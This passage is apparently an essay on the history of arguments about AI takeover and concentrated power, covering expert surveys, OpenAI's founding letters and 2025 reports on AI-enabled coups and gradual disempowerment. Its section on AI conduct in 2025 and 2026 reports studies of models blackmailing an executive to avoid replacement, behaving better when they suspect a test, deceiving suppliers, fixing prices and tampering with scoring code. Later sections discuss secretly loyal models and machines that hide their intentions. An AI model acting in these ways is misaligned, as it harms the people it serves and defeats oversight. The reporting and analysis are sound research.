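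Michie didn't report how many of the 67 answered that question. If all of them did, more than thirty researchers saw a "substantial" risk; if only twenty did, about ten saw one. We don't know what they meant by "substantial", and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it isn't clear that Michie ran the poll himself. Still, some researchers already took the idea seriously in 1972, when the poll took place.

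The question covered power but not benevolence. Most respondents also expected success in AI to enrich human intellectual and cultural life, so some may have thought, like Samuel Butler, that people could lose control and be better off.

Michie also described a meeting in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where he and nine other participants discussed computer networks that would one day run a city's banking, credit, police and electricity. They worried that people would come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled, and suggested auditing programs and building other programs to explain them. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that the participants were disingenuous in claiming that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their work, and that threats to their funding were one motive.

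The people polled at Oxford in July 2008 had the opposite bias, if they had one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophes, which is where one would expect to find people who worry about them. They asked for the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
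|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They gave no sample size and left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero.

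The median estimate for wars falls from 30 per cent for a billion deaths to 4 per cent for extinction, but the estimate for AI is the same for both. The respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill the rest, though medians from separate questions can mislead, since the person in the middle may be different each time. One would expect such answers from people who imagined a single machine far ahead of everybody else, but presumably not from people who imagined Hanson's world of many evenly matched machines.

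Sandberg and Bostrom's survey questions measured risks by deaths, so the answers wouldn't have included a takeover in which one owner ends up with everything and nobody dies. But respondents could also add other risks, and several listed a totalitarian world government.

### Two groups in early 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs, many of them among the best-known AI researchers of the time. The panel met in California at the end of February 2009.

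In their interim report as chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Some panel members wanted the public to hear that such outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt "overall comfort", but the interim report doesn't give those reasons. No one counted votes or asked for probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether the scepticism meant one chance in ten or one in a million. The panel was more concerned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI, for example in computer viruses that study their victims for a long time before acting.

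Bart Selman, one of the panel's chairs, later recalled in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. That was a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it had little to do with whether such AI would be kind. The panel's earlier comfort therefore seems to have rested mostly on the belief that such AI was far off.

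A few weeks after the Asilomar meeting, researchers who wanted to build human-level AI met in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 of them. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked in companies or independent research groups. All but four were active AI researchers. They could be called experts on the subject, but they had also staked part of their careers on human-level AI being possible.

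Another poll that Goertzel and colleagues mention shows how much this matters. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, attended mostly by researchers with other specialities, 41 per cent of respondents thought computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than fifty years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent at AGI-09 gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation well enough to seem human.

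Unlike nearly all the other surveys, the AGI-09 survey covered whether the risk from AI depends on who builds it. Respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the United States military, or a company seeking profit. Four people put the likelihood above 60 per cent for all three builders. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so if everyone answered, 17 of the 21 thought that the builder made a difference. They disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous. Some worried more about the machine, and others about the people who would control it.

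The sample of 21 volunteers is too small for the exact counts to mean much, but the answers show that people close to the work already treated the design question and the political question as linked. One respondent also forecast that in thirty years machines would do nearly all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour and eliminate almost all decently paid jobs, which is close to what Hanson's mathematical model predicts.

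The respondents were less perceptive about money. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that the respondents doubted massive funding would help much, especially if it went to a few approaches. Many expected the breakthroughs to come from a handful of dedicated researchers. Building the leading models of the 2020s took enormous spending on chips, concentrated on one broad approach. That made it harder for a lone genius to get far ahead and easier for the few companies that could pay.

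Sandberg and Bostrom ran another informal poll at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. Many respondents gave high odds to both a very good outcome and a very bad one, with less in between, so an average of their answers isn't worth reporting.

Later surveys are larger or more careful, but mostly cover other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median forecasts of the probability that AI will cause a major harm by 2050: 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 35 per cent among the general public. A disaster costing $100 billion would count as major harm, and the forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, so accepting these figures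 does not require believing that a machine takeover is plausible.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated each of 24 risks as more than 5 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. They thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and developers and governments bore the most responsibility. These likelihoods should not be added together, since many of the risks overlap.

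A later survey, *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, also addressed the question from AGI-09 about who builds the machine. Forecasters gave a 34 per cent chance that a project led by the United States government would produce the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. If that happened, they saw a 46 per cent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the system, which puts the combined chance at roughly 16 per cent. The survey didn't assume that whoever controlled the system would behave well.

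### Conduct of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 people could observe AI systems that hold conversations, write software and spend money. None of these systems is a superintelligence, which limits what can be concluded from their behaviour. Good behaviour is weak evidence of benevolence when people can still switch the system off. If a capable system treats people badly, that somewhat weakens the claim that ability brings good will, although a believer could reply that moral insight arrives only at a higher level of ability. If a system fails at business, the failure is evidence only about that system in that year.

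The clearest test of conduct under pressure may be *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, even though it could explain why blackmail is wrong. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent its replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

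In a variation, the researchers let the model consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was a test. Good behaviour during tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even for present systems.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked afterwards about matters unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised dictators or said that AIs should enslave people. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. The extra training hadn't made it much less intelligent, so this looks like a good small demonstration that models with the same ability can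 have different aims.

The result also gives some support to the other side. Training the model to behave badly in one narrow area made it behave badly in general, which suggests that it had learned human ideas of good and bad as a connected whole. If so, training in good behaviour might spread too. Models trained on human writing have not turned out like Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is highly intelligent but pursues a single absurd goal.

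Another experiment relevant to economic power is Vending-Bench (2025), a simulation built by the company Andon Labs. An AI agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2 for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its runs varied widely. In one, it misread its situation, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI as a crime.

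In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real store, a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in the spring of 2025. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, and lost money. At one point it promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. In later trials, newer models with better tools did much better, though people could still fool them.

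In February 2026, Andon Labs reported running Claude Opus 4.6 in a newer version of the simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model turned $500 into about $8,000. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it, lied to suppliers about what others were charging, and got competing agents to agree on prices. It made more money than earlier models and treated people worse. The customers were simulated, and there were signs that the model had identified them as such, so one can't infer that it would cheat real ones. The instructions also practically encouraged cheating. Still, people who hoped that rival machines would police one another did not account for price-fixing.

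Models have also cheated in tests that were not designed to elicit cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes tests of o3, a successor to OpenAI's o1. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 sometimes tampered with the code that timed or scored its work. When the researchers asked whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered that it did not.

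Having a score to raise was enough to make the model do this, without any ill will towards anyone. A rule in EURISKO earned high marks in much the same way, by taking credit for other rules' discoveries, but it could hardly have produced a warning that Lenat would object.

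## The early positions beside later arguments about concentrated power

After 2010 the argument moved from mailing lists and blogs into books, companies and research institutes. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a much wider audience in 2014, and in 2017 the founders of OpenAI were arguing about which of them might become a dictator. In 2025 three long works made the loss of ordinary people's power their main subject. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warned that one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose control of their institutions without anybody seizing them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compared AI to oil, which often makes a government rich and leaves its citizens poor.

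The table sets early arguments beside the later ones they most resemble.

| Argument | Who gains power | How | How fast | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, 1996 | One self-improving machine | It gets money, orders parts, hires people and builds assemblers | Weeks | Help give it a morality |
| Yudkowsky, 1998–2008 | One self-improving AI | Each improvement helps it find the next | An hour to a year | Design it to be benevolent |
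| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The first superintelligence, or whoever controls it | It gets too far ahead for anyone to stop it | Minutes to years | Learn to control it first, and build it for everyone's benefit |
| Drexler, 1986 | Governments | Machines replace the people a state needs | No timetable | Keep democracies in the lead |
| AI-enabled coups, 2025 | A head of state, an officer or a company executive | Loyal AI replaces people who might refuse orders | Plausible within 5 to 10 years | Rules, audits and shared access |
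| Hanson, 1994–2001 | Owners of capital | Cheap copies push wages down | Years, once machines are cheap enough | Own shares, and compensate the losers |
| The intelligence curse, 2025 | AI companies, their owners and states | Income from AI removes the reason to invest in people | Years | Spread AI widely and strengthen democracy |
| Bostrom, 2004 | Minds that care only about growth | They outgrow minds that also want other things | Depends on how fast minds can copy themselves | A singleton that taxes and regulates |
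| Gradual disempowerment, 2025 | Institutions run by AI, perhaps with no person in charge | Institutions that rely on people lose to those that don't | Gradual, with no timetable | Measure human influence, protect it and limit AI's |

An early argument anticipates a later one if both rely on the same mechanism. A shared conclusion isn't enough, because two writers can reach it for different reasons. A claim of influence needs more evidence, such as a citation or a person who took part in both debates, because a writer can repeat an old argument without having read it. I. J. Good and Dan Clemmensen both imagined a machine hiring people, for example, but that alone doesn't mean that Clemmensen got the idea from Good.

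### The first project to break away

In 2014, Bostrom called the danger a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world. Whether a project gets one depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead. Bostrom found that in past races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. A project with a three-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff long before its rival started, but in a ten-year takeoff the rival would be under way for all but the first three months. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely, so he took the possibility of a single winner very seriously.

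Yudkowsky had relied on the same mechanism, and the influence is clear, because the book cites both him and Hanson, and Bostrom had been arguing with them since the 1990s. Clemmensen's influence is harder to establish. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a machine hides its intentions, gets people outside to make things for it, and strikes once it no longer needs them. This resembles Clemmensen's scenario, with its purchase orders and hired hands, and Bostrom took part in the 1996 thread where Clemmensen described it. But the book credits a later scenario by Yudkowsky. Clemmensen anticipated the idea, and Bostrom could have picked it up from him, but that doesn't prove he did.

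Bostrom also answered the objection that the United States didn't take over the world when it alone had the atomic bomb. He argued that human leaders dislike large gambles, fear losing what they already have, and must persuade their colleagues, while a machine might have none of these inhibitions. This is a good answer if the machine itself holds the advantage. But a person with an obedient machine would still fear losing everything, though he would have fewer colleagues to persuade.

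Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, took a more hopeful view of a decisive advantage. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's views on policy, whatever their politics. Their worries included a race in which developers cut back on safety to be first, and a cheap "doomsday device" that a superintelligence might discover and almost anyone could then build. They therefore suggested that it might be better to take a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world if cooperation failed.

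This continues Bostrom's earlier argument for a singleton and meets the same objection, that an actor able to stop anyone else from using a doomsday device could also suppress all opposition. Davidson and his co-authors later treated such exclusive power as one of the main dangers, and recommended against a single centralized AI project unless other risks make it necessary. The disagreement is over whether careless competitors or an unchecked winner would be more dangerous, a choice Bill Joy had presented in his 2000 essay.

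### The founders' letters

OpenAI's founders faced the same dilemma. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog early the next year. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. That December, they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

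By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more money for computers than donors were likely to give. They discussed setting up a company, and Musk wanted control of it. On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might become such a dictator. Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, but told Musk that the structure he wanted would let him become one too. They also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

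Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and the letters became public in November 2024 through his lawsuit against the company. They are good evidence that people building AI took the political danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how large the danger was, because the founders were negotiating over control and each had a reason to describe someone else's control as dangerous. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, so some influence on OpenAI's founding is well documented, but the founders could have distrusted one another without reading Bostrom.

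The letters also illustrate a step in Cade's 1966 argument, that somebody will build the machine because they fear that somebody worse will. OpenAI existed partly to keep Google from having too much power, and its founders then began to worry about one another's power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but that promise can't do much to restrain the people who can change the charter.

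### Coups without soldiers

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. An AI workforce could do all of this while being loyal to him alone, so he would no longer have to win anyone's support.

He wouldn't need to replace everyone. In the earlier example, an order that needed 300 people had only a 5 per cent chance of meeting no refusal. If machines replace 270 of them, the chance rises to 74 per cent. A partly automated army could therefore make a coup much easier.

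The report allows for a dictator who didn't plan this from the start. In one of its scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is threatening it. The maker trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The flaw has no effect until the head of state gives an illegal order.

A company executive who could command AI systems without oversight would have another route to power. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so he might have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the one after it, and some of the systems could eventually run weapons for an army that doesn't know whom they serve. Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that it would still be very difficult to do this to a leading system undetected. But researchers had already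 trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears.

Exclusive access makes both routes easier. By the report's estimate, the largest AI company of 2030 could perform about 10²³ calculations a second, while a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level workers. Each could work every hour of the year, almost five times as many hours as an average American employee. The range is wide because the brain's computing power is so uncertain, but even one million workers is more than any intelligence agency employs.

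Two of these mechanisms appear in Bostrom's early writing. In 1996 he described a machine whose successors inherit its builder's values, and in 2000 he described an obedient mind that its owner can copy cheaply. The later idea of a secret loyalty passed from one generation of AI to the next adds deliberate concealment.

To prevent coups, the report recommends that developers forbid their systems to help with one, audit them for hidden loyalties, and secure them even against the company's senior executives. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers. How much protection this gives depends on how many robots a coup needs. If each of three suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of delivering disloyal systems, and a coup needs all three, the chance falls from 10 per cent with a single supplier to 0.1 per cent. If one disloyal third of the army is enough, the chance rises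 to 27 per cent. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as they could keep the other forces from intervening. Using several suppliers is therefore safest when loyal systems can detect and resist disloyal ones, much as Hanson had earlier hoped that machines would police each other.

A powerful leader might also cancel the safeguards. The report concedes this, but argues that he can't remove all of them alone and that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up. It adds that a leader who doesn't know whether he or a rival will be in a position to seize power has a good reason to support the safeguards now.

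Finally, the argument holds whether or not engineers can give a machine the goals they intend. If they can, a small group could give it the group's own goals. If they can't but the group believes they can, the group might use the machine to seize power and then lose that power to it. The group would hold back only if the machine were obviously unreliable.

### Institutions that can do without people

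Kulveit and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on a person plotting to take power or a machine seeking it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't work without people's labour, taxes and cooperation, which limits how badly institutions can treat people. The importance of the second reason is easy to overlook because people have always been necessary.

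Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Businesses therefore mostly make what people want, and people can afford it because businesses pay them. If AI does the work, people will earn less to spend, and businesses will have less reason to make what they want. The change could begin even before AI can do the work well enough, because young people who expect machines to take over a profession have little reason to train for it, which will leave fewer people able to do it.

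The same argument applies to culture, which the early debaters largely ignored. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, such an ideology could keep spreading whatever happens to its human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on one institution for protection from another can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, people are safer from the companies but more dependent on the government, which no longer needs their taxes and can stop their payments. This is a serious difficulty for Moravec's robot-funded pensions, because people's only leverage over the state would be their vote.

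Drago and Laine make a narrower argument about money, which is that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because doing so is profitable or because people can threaten their power. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling and later collects an extra $300,000 in tax on her earnings. If AI cuts those extra earnings by 90%, the government collects only $30,000 and loses $70,000 on her schooling. It then has no financial reason to run the school, though it may still do so out of kindness or fear of the voters.

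Oil states provide some evidence for this argument. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person per year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the comparable figure fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the oil money.

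Income that doesn't depend on the population makes neglect possible but not inevitable. Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil states decide how much to spend on welfare by judging what threatens their hold on power. If that is right, the dangers described in the two 2025 arguments about states and coups are worse together than either is alone, because AI could free a ruler from both needing workers and fearing crowds. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it was a democracy before it found any oil, which suggests that institutions should be made strong before the money arrives.

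Drexler made the central argument in 1986, when he wrote that a state with capable enough machines could discard its people. Later writers rely on the same mechanism, but Drexler drew a more violent conclusion from it and thought democracies would be much less dangerous. The later writers explain better how a democracy could lose its reasons to care about its people without anyone changing its constitution, and they suggest ways to check whether this is happening. Kulveit and colleagues would track how many large corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

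The remedies are less convincing than the diagnosis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI can own and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Drago and Laine want to spread AI among ordinary users and make it strengthen workers instead of replacing them. They would also protect the world against engineered diseases and similar dangers, because people who fear such attacks will ask for a central authority to prevent them. In 2000, More had recommended defences for much the same reason. This is a sensible way to reduce Joy's dilemma, although even rare failures could make a defence against an engineered plague inadequate.

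The two works disagree about whether today's rich will stay on top. Drago and Laine expect whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage for good, since nobody could then rise through talent. A child's place in society might depend on whether an uncle had worked at OpenAI. Kulveit and colleagues offer a counterexample from England, where landed aristocrats held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs rose by using abilities that money alone couldn't buy. If anyone can buy those abilities in the form of AI, people without wealth will find it harder to rise the same way, though today's rich could still lose out to machines.

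### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out serious opposition. In the scenarios he examines, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, each change reinforces the next and society moves towards catastrophe. He thinks people would notice, organize and sometimes reverse the trend.

He also argues that expectations about superintelligence can matter as much as the machines themselves. A sound bank fails if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect superintelligence might strike, riot, start a war or vote for a very different government before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity". Vinge's 1998 scenario, in which two states take enormous risks in the final hours of a race, is an early example of the same mechanism.

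Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. But they give reasons why resistance might fail and don't look closely at how it has succeeded, which Brown and Duguid did in 2000. The danger is also hardest to prove early on, when companies and governments still need people and resistance is most likely to work.

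Gradual change may not leave much time either. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's guess, but it shows that "gradual" can mean a decade rather than a century.

### Where influence can be documented

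The best-documented influence is that of Hanson and Bostrom on Kulveit and colleagues. Kulveit and colleagues cite Hanson's 2016 book on uploads, which grew out of his 1994 essay, for the advantage of workers who can be copied. They also quote Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolutionary development might erode people's core values, and mention his later image of a rich civilization with nobody conscious in it, "a Disneyland with no children". Bostrom's 2004 paper contains the early version of that image, an economy of unconscious modules.

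Bostrom's argument and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reach similar conclusions, and competition drives both. In Bostrom's argument, the agents that seek growth win because they have that goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an ordinary company replacing its staff because its competitors do, so its argument doesn't require any mind with unusual motives.

There is less evidence about where Davidson and colleagues got their argument about coups. They cite *Superintelligence* for the danger that machines themselves seize power, which they contrast with their own subject. One of them, Rose Hadshar, is among the people Bostrom and colleagues thanked for comments on their policy paper, along with Hanson, Drexler, Sandberg and Carl Shulman. She therefore had contact with the older circle, but this doesn't establish where the argument came from.

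Drago and Laine took their main idea from research on oil states and refer readers to the other two works of 2025. They have no comparable link to Drexler, so his argument counts as an anticipation of theirs rather than a source. Clemmensen's argument resembles theirs even less. His machine and their AI companies both end up with most of the economy, but the machine gets it through cunning and speed, while the companies get it by selling something everybody wants to buy.

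Even the people involved can't always settle who thought of an idea first. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that at a reunion of four Extropians in January 2026, both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said they might have invented the paperclip machine, which Bostrom made famous.

### Expensive computers and large companies

The early debaters badly underestimated how much money the leading projects would need. Clemmensen thought the hardware of 1998 might be enough. Yudkowsky was closer when he asked for a Manhattan Project, though he expected it to succeed within five years. Drago and Laine note that AI takes immense capital, and that control is likely to stay with the companies that build it, the producers of chips, robots and electricity, and the states where these companies are based.

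Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether one project could get far ahead once takeoff began. If only a few organizations can afford to take part, power is concentrated before takeoff, and rising costs could reduce their number further. But a few enormous data centres are easy for a government to find, which weakens More's objection to a ban as long as the computers remain large.

The early writers did consider the state. Cade expected rival nations to build the machines, Drexler feared what governments would do with them, and Hibbard predicted that corporations and governments would choose the machines' values. But hardly anyone described corporations and governments working together. Jedlička traces their present relationship in the United States back through decades of military research spending and tax relief for technology companies, and describes large technology firms, banks, universities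 and defence agencies as parts of one system. He sees something similar in China, where the state puts vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

A company may depend on the government for contracts and electricity while the government depends on the company for weapons and advice, which makes it hard to classify future projects as private or public. Hibbard hoped that a public agency would restrain the builders of AI, and the Extropians hoped that competing owners would restrain one another and the state. Neither approach is likely to work well if the government that regulates a company is also its biggest customer.

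### Goals or ownership

Some critics think the early debate focused on the wrong question. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces the usual framing to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which the first superintelligence is either friendly or hostile depending on its goals. Pueyo objects that this framing treats a political problem as a technical one and leaves out the economic system that produces the machine.

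To make the point, he assumes that engineers have already solved the technical problem. Every machine does exactly what its company wants, and governments do little except support markets. A company grows by reinvesting what is left of its revenue after it has paid wages, owners, taxes and the cost of worn-out equipment. The companies that keep the most therefore grow the fastest and come to dominate:

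1. Wages fall to the least a worker can live on, or to nothing if machines are cheaper.
2. Payments to owners fall as well, because companies that pay them grow more slowly.
3. People then have little to spend, so companies mostly sell to other companies.
4. The economy keeps growing, although its growth no longer benefits anyone.

Suppose two companies start at the same size and both earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. If one reinvests it all and the other pays out four of the ten points to shareholders, the first will be ten times as large as the second after about 62 years. Pueyo concludes that even the rich would lose, but he finds some hope in this because it would give them a selfish reason to support change. He favours degrowth, which combines a deliberate reduction in the economy's material scale with more sharing and democracy.

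Pueyo's second step has a gap, because a shareholder doesn't lose her wealth when a company reinvests its profits. Her shares become more valuable, and she can sell some. She loses her wealth only if she loses control of the company or if nobody will buy the shares. Pueyo expects companies without effective owners to win, but he needs to explain why owners with legal rights would let this happen. One possible reason is that machines run the companies and stop answering to shareholders, but then the machines' goals matter again.

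He makes a better point against Bostrom's earlier argument that even a tiny share of the wealth from superintelligence could give everyone a good life. If people have 1 per cent of all income, and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, people can buy only 1 per cent of the land, however large the economy becomes. They could have plenty of entertainment but not enough food, unless technology also makes food without much land or energy.

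The best reply to Pueyo's main criticism is that ownership matters only if owners can control what they own. If nobody can give a superintelligence the goals they intend, a greedy company and a public agency will lose control of it in the same way, and redistributing the shares won't help. Yudkowsky also had a political answer, since his 2004 design gave the programmers no more say than anyone else in order to keep them from taking over the world.

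That answers the charge of ignoring politics, but not the charge of neglecting how superintelligence would come about. A design that respects everyone's wishes is useful only if the people who own the computers choose to build it. The criticism also applies more to Yudkowsky's institute than to the early debate as a whole, in which Hanson wrote about wages and shares, Moravec about taxes and Hibbard about regulation. Still, the people most worried about superintelligence focused mostly on the machine's goals.

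### The reunion of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the designer and futurist Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the Extropians list, met online for an unmoderated debate. The Human+ AI Project, Vita-More's programme of discussions, organized it. The fullest accounts are one in Mindplex, by a writer who supports the transhumanist side, and an unsigned summary from Stellar Moments, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026).

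Yudkowsky had moved furthest from his old position. In 1998 he had called it immoral to build kindness towards humans into a machine, and in 2001 he had called Joy's proposed ban unworkable. By 2026 he had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wanted an international treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in any country that defied it. According to Mindplex, he had come to regard Friendly AI as a failed project because companies build systems whose inner workings they don't understand. He had more hope for making people more intelligent, since many people are already friendly. In Stellar Moments' account, he imagined a hundred very cautious uploaded minds who alter one of themselves at a time and check the result.

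More's views had changed much less. He argued, as he had in 2000, that stopping the technology would abandon people it could save, this time from ageing, and that only an authoritarian world government could enforce a ban. He also doubted that several AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people just as a machine with one such goal would. This is still the best reply to the case for many-sided minds that Forste made in 1996.

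Sandberg took a position between them. He thought that several imperfect safeguards might be enough together, as stacked slices of Swiss cheese can cover one another's holes. If each of five layers independently misses one failure in ten, only one in 100,000 gets through. But a clever machine would look for a path through all five, so the layers wouldn't be independent. Sandberg accepted that the safeguards would eventually fail. He took treaties seriously, but pointed out that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, which would make it harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The cost of computing, which the early debaters missed, therefore makes Yudkowsky's treaty easier to enforce, but the treaty may become unenforceable as that cost falls.

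Vita-More wanted people and machines to give some consideration to each other's preferences. Others on her side spoke of trade and mutual concessions, and warned that machines treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves. Hanson had said something similar in 1996, and the hope still has the limit described earlier. On the project's website, Vita-More also objects that Yudkowsky assumes rigid goals in his metaphors and treats a possibility as a certainty. That is a fair objection to the title of his book, though even a much lower probability of extinction would be alarming.

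A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had debated Mark Miller, a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, for four hours on the same question. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025) reports that Miller thinks a ban would make a singleton more likely, and that he regards a singleton as the greatest danger. It says he would spread power widely and preserve human institutions while AI develops, which is recognizably the Extropian position of the 1990s. Yudkowsky would answer that a machine nobody can control is no safer with many owners than with one.

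Most people at the reunion argued about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone and whether trying to prevent it would create a tyranny. Neither Mindplex nor Stellar Moments reports any discussion of who would own the machines if everyone survived.
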